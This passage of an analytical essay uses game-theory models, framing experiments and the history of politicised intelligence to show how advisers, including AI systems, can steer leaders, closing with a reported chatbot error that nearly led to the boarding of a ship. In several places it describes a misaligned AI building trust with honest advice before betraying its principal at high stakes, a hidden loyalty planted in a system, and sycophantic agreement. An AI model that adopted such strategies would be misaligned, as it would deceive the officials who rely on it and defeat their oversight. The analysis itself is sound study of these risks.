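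The minister could also let the adviser set the budget. He would always spend £50 million too much, so her loss would be b squared, or 0.0025, which is less than a sixth of what she loses by deciding herself after hearing his vague advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) showed that a principal prefers to hand over control unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty.

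A refinement is to let the adviser choose any budget up to a ceiling. Wolitzky puts the best ceiling at 1 − b when the bias b is below 0.5. The table shows the minister's expected loss under each arrangement.

| Adviser bias | Ignore the adviser | Listen, then decide | Hand over the decision | Hand it over with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.20 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
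| 0.27 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 | 0.0467 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

At a bias of 0.27, the adviser's advice is worthless to the decision-maker, but she would do better by letting him decide than by deciding alone.

Dessein found that a principal who lets the adviser decide but keeps a veto is usually worse off than if she gave up the veto, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A likely reason is that an adviser who fears a refusal shapes his proposal to win her approval, so it again reveals less than he knows. In this model, requiring human sign-off on an AI system's recommendations reduces the information they contain as well as taking time, though officials often describe sign-off as a safeguard whose only drawback is delay.

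The case for delegation weakens when the expert chooses what to find out. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert with full control investigates only what he needs for his own preferred decision. If he has to persuade a principal who discounts self-serving research, he may have reason to study what matters to her as well, and they identify cases in which she does better by keeping the decision. *Accept or Reject* describes a setting with yes-or-no choices in which an uninformed principal gets the same outcome whether she listens to a biased agent or hands over authority. The agent recommends some unpromising projects, but enough promising ones that accepting is still her best response. The more biased he is, the more likely she is to accept a bad project.

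Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew the distinction behind these results in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In their model, both a principal and her subordinate can investigate possible projects. If she learns enough, she picks the project she prefers. If she learns nothing, she approves his proposal, provided she expects their interests to be close enough. A minister who has time to study one file in ten gives her adviser real authority over most of the other nine, although she signs all ten. The Ming emperors who let eunuchs copy out replies in red ink were in much the same position.

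Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, identify an equilibrium in which the adviser gets exactly what he would choose if he had full authority. Their setting has many possible actions and much that the principal doesn't know. In the budget example, she can improve on a recommendation by spending a little less. In a complex problem, she can know that one plan works and still have little idea how a slightly different plan would turn out, so she has no easy correction to make. Many questions that leaders bring to strategic advisers look more like the complex problem than the budget example.

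None of this amounts to capture, because the minister knows what her adviser wants and decides that his help is worth the price.

### Why an enemy may give good advice for years

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) dropped the assumption that the principal knows the adviser's motives. She has to infer them from his conduct, so an adviser earns trust by repeatedly giving her accurate and valuable information. An adviser with opposed aims can earn trust the same way, then mislead her for his own gain and lose that trust.

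Suppose a principal faces ten decisions worth 1 each and then one worth 100 (the numbers are invented), and her adviser is an enemy who loses whatever she gains. He loses 10 in total by giving good advice on the small decisions, but he keeps his post for the large one, where a lie will gain him 100. If he lied at the start, he would gain 1 and lose his job. An enemy who understands this gives the same advice as a friend on all ten small decisions. A principal who began by thinking there was a 10% chance that he was an enemy should still think so after ten good answers, because a friend and an enemy would both have given them. If enemies sometimes lied early, a clean record would be some reassurance, but it would still be weak evidence of how he would advise on a decision with far higher stakes than any before it.

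The same incentive can benefit the principal. If no decision ever becomes important enough to justify betrayal, she may get good advice for her whole career from someone who wishes her harm. Sobel treats this as a reason long-term relationships can work without binding contracts. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how reputation affects the use of secret intelligence sources, observe that trust-building typically comes before exploitation. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a model of double agents forced to serve two rival agencies, predicts that the arrangement must eventually collapse, but by then the agent may already have betrayed one agency on the most important matter.

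A misaligned AI would need to plan ahead and recognise high stakes to follow the strategy of Sobel's enemy. An outsider could produce the same pattern in a system that does neither by planting a secret loyalty that affects its advice on only one subject, such as a particular border dispute. Its advice on everything else would remain honest, so a long record of good answers on tax and transport wouldn't reveal the loyalty.

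### How a prosecutor can win without lying

An adviser can also steer a principal by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

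If the prosecutor investigated nothing, the judge would acquit everyone, and if he always uncovered the truth, she would convict 30%. He does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A judge who sees an incriminating result knows that guilt and innocence are equally likely, so she convicts. The conviction rate is 60%, even though the prosecutor reports everything truthfully and the judge knows he designed the investigation to get convictions.

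The judge gains nothing from this evidence. She would reach the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100 if she simply acquitted everyone. With the prosecutor's investigation, she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is again right in 70 cases. An AI research assistant that chooses which records to search and which comparisons to run has the same kind of power over an official, even if it reports every finding accurately.

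Robertson extends the example to a judge who especially dislikes convicting the innocent, and shows that the prosecutor must know precisely how strong this dislike is. Suppose a wrongful conviction is twice as bad for her as a just verdict is good. In Robertson's set-up, she then convicts only if she is at least 75% sure of guilt. The investigation designed for the original judge would leave her at most 50% sure, so she would convict nobody. If the prosecutor knew her threshold, he could still get 40% of defendants convicted. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't even know how common guilt is. An AI adviser that talked to an official every day would have a good opportunity to learn what evidence the official needs before acting.

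The result also depends on the prosecutor being unable to hide an unwelcome finding. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2020) examine institutions whose superiors may pressure them to hide such findings, and note that an audience believes good news only from a source that can deliver bad news. A developer who decides how a model will handle evidence before any official asks it a question comes fairly close to making the prosecutor's commitment. But the judge can see how the prosecutor designed the investigation, while few ministries could examine a commercial model that way.

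### When a second adviser helps

A principal who distrusts one adviser can ask another. *A model of expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, extends Crawford and Sobel's model by letting the principal consult two experts in turn. She never gains from hearing both if they lean in the same direction, but always does if they lean in opposite directions. In the budget example, a second official who also wanted a larger budget would have little reason to expose the first one's exaggeration, but an official from the finance ministry would have good reason to. Even opposed experts don't reveal the whole truth in a single round, but they may in an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal.

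*A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds instead that a principal can benefit from a second expert who is as biased as the first or more so, and that she prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. She can also gain by committing to an "element of surprise". Whether she should choose a second adviser with a similar or an opposite bias therefore depends partly on what she can credibly promise to do with the advice.

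The principal might also threaten to punish disagreement. If two advisers both know the truth, and she can respond to any conflict between their reports with a decision both would hate, neither gains by lying alone. Wolitzky notes that this arrangement isn't very robust. If either adviser occasionally makes an honest mistake, she can no longer respond to disagreement however she likes, because she has to work out which report is more likely to be right.

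In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002), Marco Battaglini found a more robust method for decisions with more than one dimension. Suppose the minister must choose how much to spend on repairing a bridge and how long to close it. The engineer wants to spend too much but has no stake in the length of the closure. The haulage lobbyist wants too short a closure but doesn't care about the cost. The minister asks the engineer how long the closure should last and the lobbyist how much the repair should cost, and neither has a reason to lie. The method extends to any two advisers whose biases don't lie along the same line, because each can report on the aspects of the problem that his bias doesn't affect.

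It can fail when the dimensions constrain each other. If a fixed budget has to cover both the repair and the cost of diverting traffic, the engineer may understate the closure needed to free money for construction. Both advisers must also know the answer to the question they are asked, and a haulage lobbyist may not know it.

The minister could easily consult two AI systems, but she might not know which way either leans. Systems from rival developers might favour opposite sides in a dispute between those developers, but the same side on whether to regulate AI at all. Systems trained on similar material may also make the same mistakes, a problem that none of these models of strategic disagreement covers.

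### Which assumptions fail for an AI adviser

Knowing the adviser's bias matters most. A minister can guess that an official wants a bigger department, but she has much less to go on with an AI system. Suppose she lets the system set the budget because she believes its bias is 0.05, when there is a one in ten chance that it is 0.6. Her expected loss is then about 0.038 rather than 0.0025, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case. A spending ceiling of 0.95 would reduce the loss to about 0.022, without increasing her loss if the bias is small. But a ceiling protects her only against an adviser who wants too much, and an AI system might lean towards overspending on one subject and underspending on another.

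The models also assume that the principal understands her adviser's strategy. Little (2023) explicitly limits an overview of formal work on persuasion to targets who know how the speaker behaves and update their beliefs correctly. *The Economics of Advice* (2011) relaxes this assumption for financial advisers, who don't know how sophisticated a client is. In the budget example, a credulous minister would believe any figure, so the adviser would name the budget he wanted. Her loss would be b squared, the same as if she had let him decide. With a bias of 0.05, she would do better than a minister who understood his strategy. With a bias of 0.5, she would lose 0.25, three times as much as if she had ignored him. Credulity therefore does little harm while an adviser's aims stay close to hers, but she may not notice when they move away.

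She must also know what the messages mean. "High" is useful in the budget example because both sides understand it to mean anything above £467 million. She can learn how a human adviser uses words over the years, but an update could change how an AI system uses a word such as "likely" without anyone telling her. A more basic difficulty is specifying what the messages are about. One objection in the online discussion of *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist's post applying Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to persuasive AI, is that listing all the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases.

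Cheap talk may also be the wrong model for a system whose developer has trained it not to state falsehoods. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which advisers can withhold information but can't lie. In the simplest of these, a principal who knows that her adviser has a report can assume the worst if he withholds it, so he has a reason to disclose everything except the worst news. That protection fails if she doesn't know what he has left out. The minister in the earlier bridge example had no reason to suspect that her AI system had reduced a warning about cracks to a single line.

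An AI system may not act strategically. Crawford and Sobel's adviser is vague because he would adjust his advice in response to any discount the minister applied, whereas a system with a fixed bias wouldn't. If it always added £50 million, and she discovered this by comparing its past estimates with what repairs actually cost, she could subtract £50 million and recover the exact figure. She would therefore be better off than with a human adviser who had the same bias but acted strategically.

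The slant may not stay fixed, however, because the developer can act strategically even if the system doesn't. A company might sell an advisory system to ministries, profit from the projects they approve, and keep whichever version of the system leads to the largest budgets. If ministers began to subtract £50 million from the system's estimates, versions that added another £50 million would lead to larger budgets, so the company would include the increase in its next release. The system would then respond to the ministers' discount just as the human adviser did, without representing their beliefs or planning anything.

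## How does choosing the options and the words steer the choice?

In the cheap talk model, the adviser's power comes from knowing something the minister doesn't. But an adviser who chooses which options reach the minister can steer her even if she knows exactly what each of them would do.

### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies officials who propose a budget that voters can only accept or reject. The same logic applies to a single principal who can only accept or reject her adviser's proposal. Suppose policies lie on a line from 0 to 10. The principal wants 5, her adviser wants 10, and if she does nothing the result will be 1. Because inaction would leave her 4 away from what she wants, she will accept anything closer. The adviser offers 8.9, which is 3.9 away, and she accepts it, though she would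 have preferred anything between 1.1 and 8.9 if he had offered it.

The worse the result of inaction, the more the adviser can get. If inaction yielded 3, he could get just under 7. If it yielded 5, he could get nothing more. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge and spend as much as possible. The worse the old bridge, the more the voters will approve for the new one, although an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the state of the old one. They apply the same reasoning to a reform then before the US Congress, which would have made programmes justify their budgets from zero every few years. If legislators can't imagine closing a programme, starting from zero makes it unthinkable for them to refuse the agency's proposal, which strengthens the agency.

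On these assumptions, the principal always ends up at least slightly better off than if she had done nothing. She loses that protection if the adviser also tells her what inaction would lead to. Suppose inaction would really yield 3, but he convinces her that it would yield 1. She accepts 8.9 and ends up 3.9 from what she wants, when doing nothing would have left her 2 away. An AI system that drafts both the proposal and the paragraph headed "do nothing" could mislead her in the same way, whether a developer or an outsider has slanted it or it is mistaken.

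One more option can remove most of this power. If a colleague adds 6 to the list, she chooses 6. If a second adviser who wants 0 can also make proposals, each adviser has to offer something closer to 5 than the other does, until both offer 5. She doesn't need the second adviser if she can send the first one back for another option, because refusing 8.9 no longer leaves her with 1. But asking again may cause a delay, and if that delay is as bad for her as being 1 point away from what she wants, he can still get just under 6. AI systems shorten the delay because they can produce a new option in seconds, but asking again helps only if the system can and will produce the missing option.

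A longer list does nothing by itself. If the adviser offers 0, 8.9 and 10, the principal has three options and still chooses 8.9.

### Option Two

Henry Kissinger, who became President Richard Nixon's national security adviser in January 1969, described that kind of list as normal practice. In Time's *Crisis and Confrontation*, he wrote that a department forced to present options will typically put its favourite between two absurd ones. A president who knew nothing could satisfy his departments by "blindly choosing Option Two". Kissinger also thought the more formal procedures of the Eisenhower years risked leaving the president with a single recommendation to approve or reject. A president who rejected it had no workable alternative, like Romer and Rosenthal's voters.

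Before he took office, Kissinger had proposed a remedy in a memorandum to Nixon of 27 December 1968, printed in *Organization and Management of U.S. Foreign Policy, 1969–1972*. He set out a new system for the National Security Council, where the president discusses foreign and defence policy with his senior advisers. The council would receive "all the realistic alternatives", with the costs and benefits of each and the views of every interested agency. Its papers would not include extreme alternatives as straw men, and a review group would check each paper for missing options before the council saw it.

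Nixon approved the plan, which also made Kissinger chairman of the review group. It gave him responsibility for the council's agenda, at the president's direction and in consultation with the secretary of state. The departments lost some of their power to choose the president's options, and much of it passed to Kissinger. *The Compleat Henry Kissinger*, a hostile 1971 article in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, claimed that he used that power to strike "immediate withdrawal" from the options paper on Vietnam. By its account, this left his own plan to hand the fighting over to South Vietnamese forces as the most moderate on the list.

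Even if the claim is true, Nixon already knew that the United States could leave Vietnam, because protesters were demanding it in the streets. Striking the option from the memorandum would still have left him without a worked-out plan for withdrawal to compare with the others. But an omission does more damage when the principal has never heard of the missing option. The transport minister in the bridge example could have asked about closing the bridge without any help, but she was much less likely to ask about temporary steel props.

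### Issues that never reach a decision

An options paper at least tells the principal that there is something to decide, but an adviser can also keep a question from reaching the principal at all. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963) criticised scholars for looking for power only where somebody was making a decision. They used "nondecision-making" for the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. In a ministry, one such procedure is sorting the mail. A transport minister's AI system might file away a bridge inspector's request to see her, so that she never decides whether to meet him.

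Bachrach and Baratz also separate influence from manipulation. A person under someone's influence understands what the other wants, whereas a successful manipulator hides both the demand and its source from the target. Capture by an adviser usually looks more like manipulation, because the principal hasn't given informed consent.

Their discussion of "anticipated reactions" helps explain why frequent agreement with an adviser is weak evidence of capture. If a president sends Congress only the bills that most members already like, Congress will pass all of them even though he has no power over it. A sycophantic AI system could have the same perfect record by recommending whatever the minister already favoured. The adviser who offered 8.9 would also have a perfect record, but he got nearly everything he wanted. An investigator could distinguish the two only by finding out what the principal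 would have chosen from a fuller list.

Debnam (1975) objected in *Nondecisions and Power* that the idea of a nondecision mixes up covert control with the general bias of a political system. The objection applies strongly to AI advisers. A system might bury a minister's letters about rural bridges because someone had instructed it to, or because its training data contained little on the subject. Only the first would be capture, if it happened regularly, but the minister would miss the same letters in both cases and couldn't tell from her inbox which it was.

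### The same facts in different words

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of framing in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. Some chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that 400 people would certainly die under the first programme, and that the second carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Both versions describe the same two programmes, and each programme results in an average of 400 deaths. Yet *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) recounts that people were much more likely to choose the certain outcome when the description emphasised gains.

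Politicians spend their careers choosing words to sway others, so one might expect them to do better. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the disease problem to members of parliament and samples of citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The results in *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* cover 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens.

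| Share choosing the risky programme | Lives saved | Deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| Citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 points |

The politicians clearly didn't resist the framing better than the citizens did, though the sample is too small to show that they resisted it less. It included only 29 Israeli members, so the effect in Israel alone could have been chance. Making the politicians feel more accountable for their answers had no reliable effect on their willingness to take risks. In a separate experiment, Sheffer and Loewen (2018), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, found that gain and loss frames also changed stated preferences among 440 local politicians in the United States.

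A single label can have a similar effect. Sheffer and colleagues offered 377 politicians two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and the other with 5% of each, and varied which plan they described as the status quo. The share of politicians choosing the 3% plan was 69% when it had that label and 34% when the 5% plan had it. Whoever drafts a minister's briefing decides which course to call "continuing current policy", and on many issues more than one course could plausibly carry that name.

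Another of their experiments described a government loan programme that had failed to earn back its $500 million. The department in charge wanted another $100 million and expected to recover both the new money and the earlier shortfall. Some 84% of the politicians voted to extend the programme, against 71% of the citizens. Sheffer and colleagues see this as letting past losses drive new spending, but a politician who believed the forecast had a sound reason to vote yes. The result may partly reflect how readily politicians trust a forecast from the officials who want the money.

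All of these were hypothetical choices that the politicians made alone. In a real debate, an opponent would usually supply the other frame, and the public would hear about 400 deaths as well as 200 lives saved. A minister reading a single draft alone has no opponent to do this, but she can ask for every important risk to be stated both as a chance of success and as a chance of failure. If her decision changes with the wording, she doesn't yet have a settled preference that the adviser could follow or undermine, and she should probably think for longer before she signs.

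### When the draft changes the writer

Choosing options and frames affects one decision at a time, but drafting may also change what the principal believes. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write an online post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions expressed in the posts, according to 500 independent judges, and shifted the writers' answers in a later survey about social media.

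Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total for *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. Participants wrote about public issues while an AI assistant suggested ways to complete their sentences, with a slant the researchers had chosen. The issues included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardised tests in schools, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position.

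The shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. That would move a neutral person halfway to the next answer, which is enough to matter for someone undecided but wouldn't turn a firm opponent of the death penalty into a supporter. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and didn't notice the slant or the change in their own views.

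The suggestions had a stronger effect than giving people prewritten arguments. Participants' attitudes shifted even when the researchers told them about the bias, either before or after they wrote, as Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports. A label on a ministry's drafting tool saying that its output may be biased would therefore probably give little protection, though it might help in other ways, such as by prompting an aide to check the draft.

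The shift in opinion reportedly occurred even in people who didn't accept the suggested text, so self-persuasion through writing an opinion in one's own words probably doesn't fully explain it. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people who wrote with an opinionated assistant, suggests that the influence starts earlier, while people are looking for ideas. Its participants moved from searching their memories to evaluating and elaborating on the AI's ideas. A writer who rejects a suggestion may still have spent time thinking about the assistant's topic instead of her own. If this is right, a minister might protect herself better by writing down her own position before she opens the drafting tool than by reading a warning on the tool.

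These results don't transfer directly to leaders. The participants were members of the public writing short texts, and the surveys followed straight afterwards, so they can't show whether the change would last. A prime minister usually has public commitments on the death penalty and a staff who would notice if a speech contradicted them. But she may have no commitments on newer or more technical questions, such as how to regulate AI. She might also use the same assistant every day for years. The researchers chose the slant, as a developer or an outsider with access to the system could. Their experiments show that a slant can influence people, but they are not evidence that commercial assistants have one, or that any AI system has used drafting to pursue its own aims.

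Many leaders also don't write their own speeches, which weakens any effect that depends on the act of writing. These findings shouldn't be applied to summaries either, because a minister who reads a summary isn't writing anything. A slanted summary would have to influence the minister through what it leaves out and how it words the rest.

However, a draft can change policy without changing anyone's mind, as Choi Soon-sil's edits to President Park's speeches could. A legislator who reads out an AI-written speech is likewise bound by its wording. Readers may also get a false impression of the person whose name is on the text. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats this distortion as separate from any change in the writer's views. If a drafting tool made a minister's letter sound firmer than she felt, a foreign government might respond to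 the firmer position, and she would then have to defend it or back down in public.

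## How has intelligence advice been bent, and what does AI add?

Intelligence agencies leave a fuller record than most advisers because they write their advice down, and after a disaster legislators and commissions read the drafts and question the people who wrote them. In some of the best-known failures, the leader wanted a particular answer and the adviser supplied it. Politicised intelligence, meaning analysis bent to fit a policy or a leader's wishes, can therefore be the reverse of capture, with the leader steering the adviser. But an adviser or an outsider can also exploit a leader's wishes for their own ends.

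### Who bends the advice

The political scientist Joshua Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, distinguishes direct from indirect pressure. A leader applies direct pressure by trying to change a particular conclusion, rewarding analysts who comply and threatening those who don't. Indirect pressure consists only of hints about which answer would be welcome, so it is hard to prove. During the American Civil War, the detective Allan Pinkerton gave General George McClellan ever higher estimates of the opposing Confederate army, which suited McClellan because he was reluctant to attack. Pinkerton had political ambitions and may have wanted to please McClellan, but he also counted troops so badly that he might have overestimated anyway.

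Analysts can also slant their work to suit their own views. From 1965 to 1970, CIA economists argued that Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, would not let North Vietnam ship arms through the port of Sihanoukville. They kept to this view despite growing signs that it was wrong, and changed it only in mid-1970, when the officers who had overthrown Sihanouk produced proof. *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square* (Warner, 2019) cites a CIA history whose author interviewed the surviving participants and found that some had believed the US military wanted to expand the war into Cambodia and were determined not to give it an excuse. President Nixon suspected the analysts of bias and sent troops into Cambodia in spring 1970 anyway, so they did not capture him.

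An outside source can bend advice by telling a government what it already hopes or fears, even if the officials who pass the story on are honest. An asylum seeker in Germany and a group of Iraqi exiles both did this before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003.

### Why a leader would press the analysts

A leader who dislikes an intelligence estimate can ignore it. No law obliges a president to read one, and trying to change it risks a scandal. Rovner's explanation, which he later developed in the book *Fixing the Facts* (2011), is that leaders press analysts anyway when they have publicly committed to a controversial policy and face doubters who can hurt them, such as voters, their own party, the legislature or a single-issue lobby. A leader in that position looks irresolute if he changes course because of an unwelcome estimate and irrational if he carries on regardless. He can avoid both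 problems by getting the agencies to agree with him.

Leaders value intelligence analysts' agreement because analysts hold secrets that critics can't check and have a reputation for staying out of politics. Leaders therefore press analysts hardest when a policy is contested and hard to reverse, which is also when an honest estimate would be most useful. Rovner expects leaders who haven't publicly committed to a policy, or who face no serious opposition, to leave analysts alone, since a dissenting report would do those leaders little harm.

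Rovner tested this against a simpler theory, that politicisation happens when leaders and analysts work too closely together. In Washington, intelligence officials drafted the main estimates without policymakers and recorded disagreements in footnotes. In London, officials from ministers' departments sat on the committee that approved assessments, and it recorded no dissent. If the simpler theory were right, British ministers would have pressed their analysts over Iraq, while American leaders would merely have picked out the reports they liked. Rovner concludes that both governments applied pressure, and that it intensified as they committed themselves and met opposition. The comparison covers two allies preparing for the same war, so it is suggestive at best.

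### How "probably" became "has"

UN inspectors, who had supplied most of what American agencies knew about Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, left the country in 1998. For the next few years the agencies' analysts were cautious. In 1999 they judged that Iraq was "probably" still working on biological agents, and in late 2000 that it had up to 100 tons of chemical agent and ingredients. In October 2002 they told Congress that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons", including 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent.

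The case that Iraq had biological weapons relied heavily on an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. From 2000 he told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed on his claims but were reluctant to let Americans question him. The one American intelligence officer who met him found him apparently hung over. Some CIA officials had doubts, and nobody could confirm the laboratories through other sources. Even so, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated more than 100 papers based on his reporting alone, and according to Rovner, together they raised fears of Iraqi progress. In 2011 he told The Guardian that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

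The nuclear case against Iraq relied partly on 60,000 aluminium tubes it had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Centrifuge engineers at the Department of Energy replied that the tubes matched the casings of a known artillery rocket and were poorly suited to enrichment. The two sides circulated competing papers through the summer of 2001. A year later, the CIA confidently told senior officials that the tubes were for enrichment, though it had no new evidence of their purpose.

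The October document was a National Intelligence Estimate, which is supposed to represent the combined judgement of all the agencies. Senators had asked for it in September because a vote on war was approaching. Drafting began on 12 September and the estimate reached Congress on 1 October. Analysts later told Senate staff that they had assembled much of it from earlier papers. The top figure of 500 tons came from the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War. Part of the evidence for the increase was imagery of what looked like decontamination vehicles, but a State Department analyst pointed out that crews handling ordinary munitions also need safety trucks.

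Three days later the CIA released a shorter version to the public. It left out phrases such as "we judge" and described the dispute over the tubes as one between "most intelligence specialists" and "some" others, which hid that whole agencies disagreed.

Warner, a historian at the Department of Defense, holds the senators partly responsible. He suggests that critics of the war may have requested the estimate for material to use against President Bush, and he argues that its conclusions were consistent with what the agencies had told the Clinton administration. Congress did set the hurried deadline, but the claim of consistency is doubtful because the top estimate of the chemical stockpile had risen fivefold in two years and the agencies had never before stated that Iraq held a stock of biological weapons.

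### The exiles' reports

Ahmed Chalabi led the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that took American money and wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The group introduced journalists and officials to defectors who told stories about weapons. In June 2002 it told a Senate committee that its information went directly to an official at the Pentagon and another in the vice president's office. Critics called this "stovepiping", because raw reports reached senior officials without analysts first comparing them with other evidence. A month earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned that one of the group's defectors was a fabricator. His claims about mobile laboratories still appeared in the October estimate and in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations the following February.

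The official inquiries disagreed about how much the exiles mattered. The Silberman-Robb commission, which Bush had appointed, reported in 2005 that the exiles' sources had little effect on the weapons assessments and that Curveball had no connection with the exiles. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2006 that false information from the exiles' sources had supported key judgements. Both can be partly right, since Curveball was the main source of the errors about biological weapons and the exiles' defector seemed to confirm his story.

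Some officials also bypassed the analysts. A small Pentagon group searched existing reports for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and in August 2002 it briefed the CIA, saying the agency had failed to connect the evidence. The briefing infuriated George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, but Rovner writes that the CIA then began to play down the gaps in its information. One briefer later said that she had mostly summarised the CIA's own reports. That may be true, but a selection of accurate reports can still mislead, as the prosecutor's investigation did in the model of persuasion.

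It is hard to call any of this capture, because Chalabi and the Bush administration both wanted Saddam Hussein gone, and the administration had decided on that before most of these reports arrived. The exiles made the president's existing aim easier to defend. Chalabi told The Daily Telegraph in 2004 that he and his colleagues were "heroes in error".

### Did anyone press the analysts?

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that it had found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements on Iraq's weapons. The Silberman-Robb commission agreed. The analysts it interviewed all denied that political pressure had led them to alter a judgement, although the commission conceded that they had worked in a climate that did not encourage scepticism. Its mandate did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence.

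SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, an interview about his book, presents the book as showing that the inquiries were "fundamentally wrong" about what had happened. Critics such as Paul Pillar, who had been the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, argued that analysts can be pressured without being given an order. Analysts knew which answer the White House wanted, and reports that supplied it got through more easily than those that didn't. An analyst who has adjusted to this may sincerely tell an investigator that nobody influenced him.

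The critics' strongest evidence is that agencies wrote differently for different readers. In 2002 a classified Defense Intelligence Agency paper stated that there was no reliable information on whether Iraq was producing chemical weapons. A later DIA paper that policymakers were unlikely to see was similarly careful. Reports for policymakers became firmer over the same months. Some of this has innocent explanations. Summaries for busy people usually lose their caveats, and military planners wanted to know the worst their troops might face. But neither explains why the agencies' judgements grew more confident over the year while their evidence barely changed.

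Direct pressure is easier to document in the weeks after the estimate. When newspapers reported a split between the CIA and the White House, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, urged Tenet to "clarify the issue". Tenet told The New York Times that his agency's views were consistent with the president's, and later regretted the statement because it made him look partisan. In December his deputy gave Bush a dry summary of the evidence. "Nice try," the president said, adding that it wouldn't convince the public. Tenet later described the session as a marketing meeting. These episodes concern how officials presented the intelligence, so they don't show whether pressure had already shaped the estimate.

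Later disputes have been just as hard to resolve. In 2015 civilian analysts complained that officials at US Central Command were changing their conclusions to make the war against the Islamic State look more successful. Rovner observed in *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?* that critics were calling this a clear case of politicization, although the first report contained little detail. The Pentagon's inspector general did not substantiate the claim of deliberate falsification.

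### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

The near-boarding of a Chinese ship in spring 2026 is the best-known case of AI distorting intelligence advice, but nobody has publicly confirmed the details. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* notes that neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command in Hawaii responded to CNN's questions. Other outlets, including Ynet in *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), relayed CNN's account, so their articles do not independently confirm it.

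All four of CNN's sources said that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, but according to Hindustan Times, only two described armed personnel preparing to board, with aircraft already in the air. The chatbot had used secret signals intelligence, open sources and details from the ship's manifest. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

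The analyst in Hawaii apparently sent out the chatbot's reading of the cargo without anyone first contesting it. If the account is right, the error depended on that lack of challenge, but it didn't require a leader who wanted a particular answer, an analyst with a cause or a source with a grievance. In 2001, by contrast, engineers at another agency challenged the CIA's reading of the aluminium tubes, and their objections stayed on file even after officials stopped listening. Some services keep devil's advocate units to raise such objections, but these units can't review every report if AI lets analysts write far more of them.

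One source told CNN that similar fabrications had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Others said that AI was putting analysts under pressure to work faster, and that they had no single standard for checking its output. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 calls for giving AI tools to its three million personnel "at all classification levels". But officials caught the mistake in time, and nothing in the accounts indicates that the developer, an outsider or the AI system was trying to cause a confrontation.

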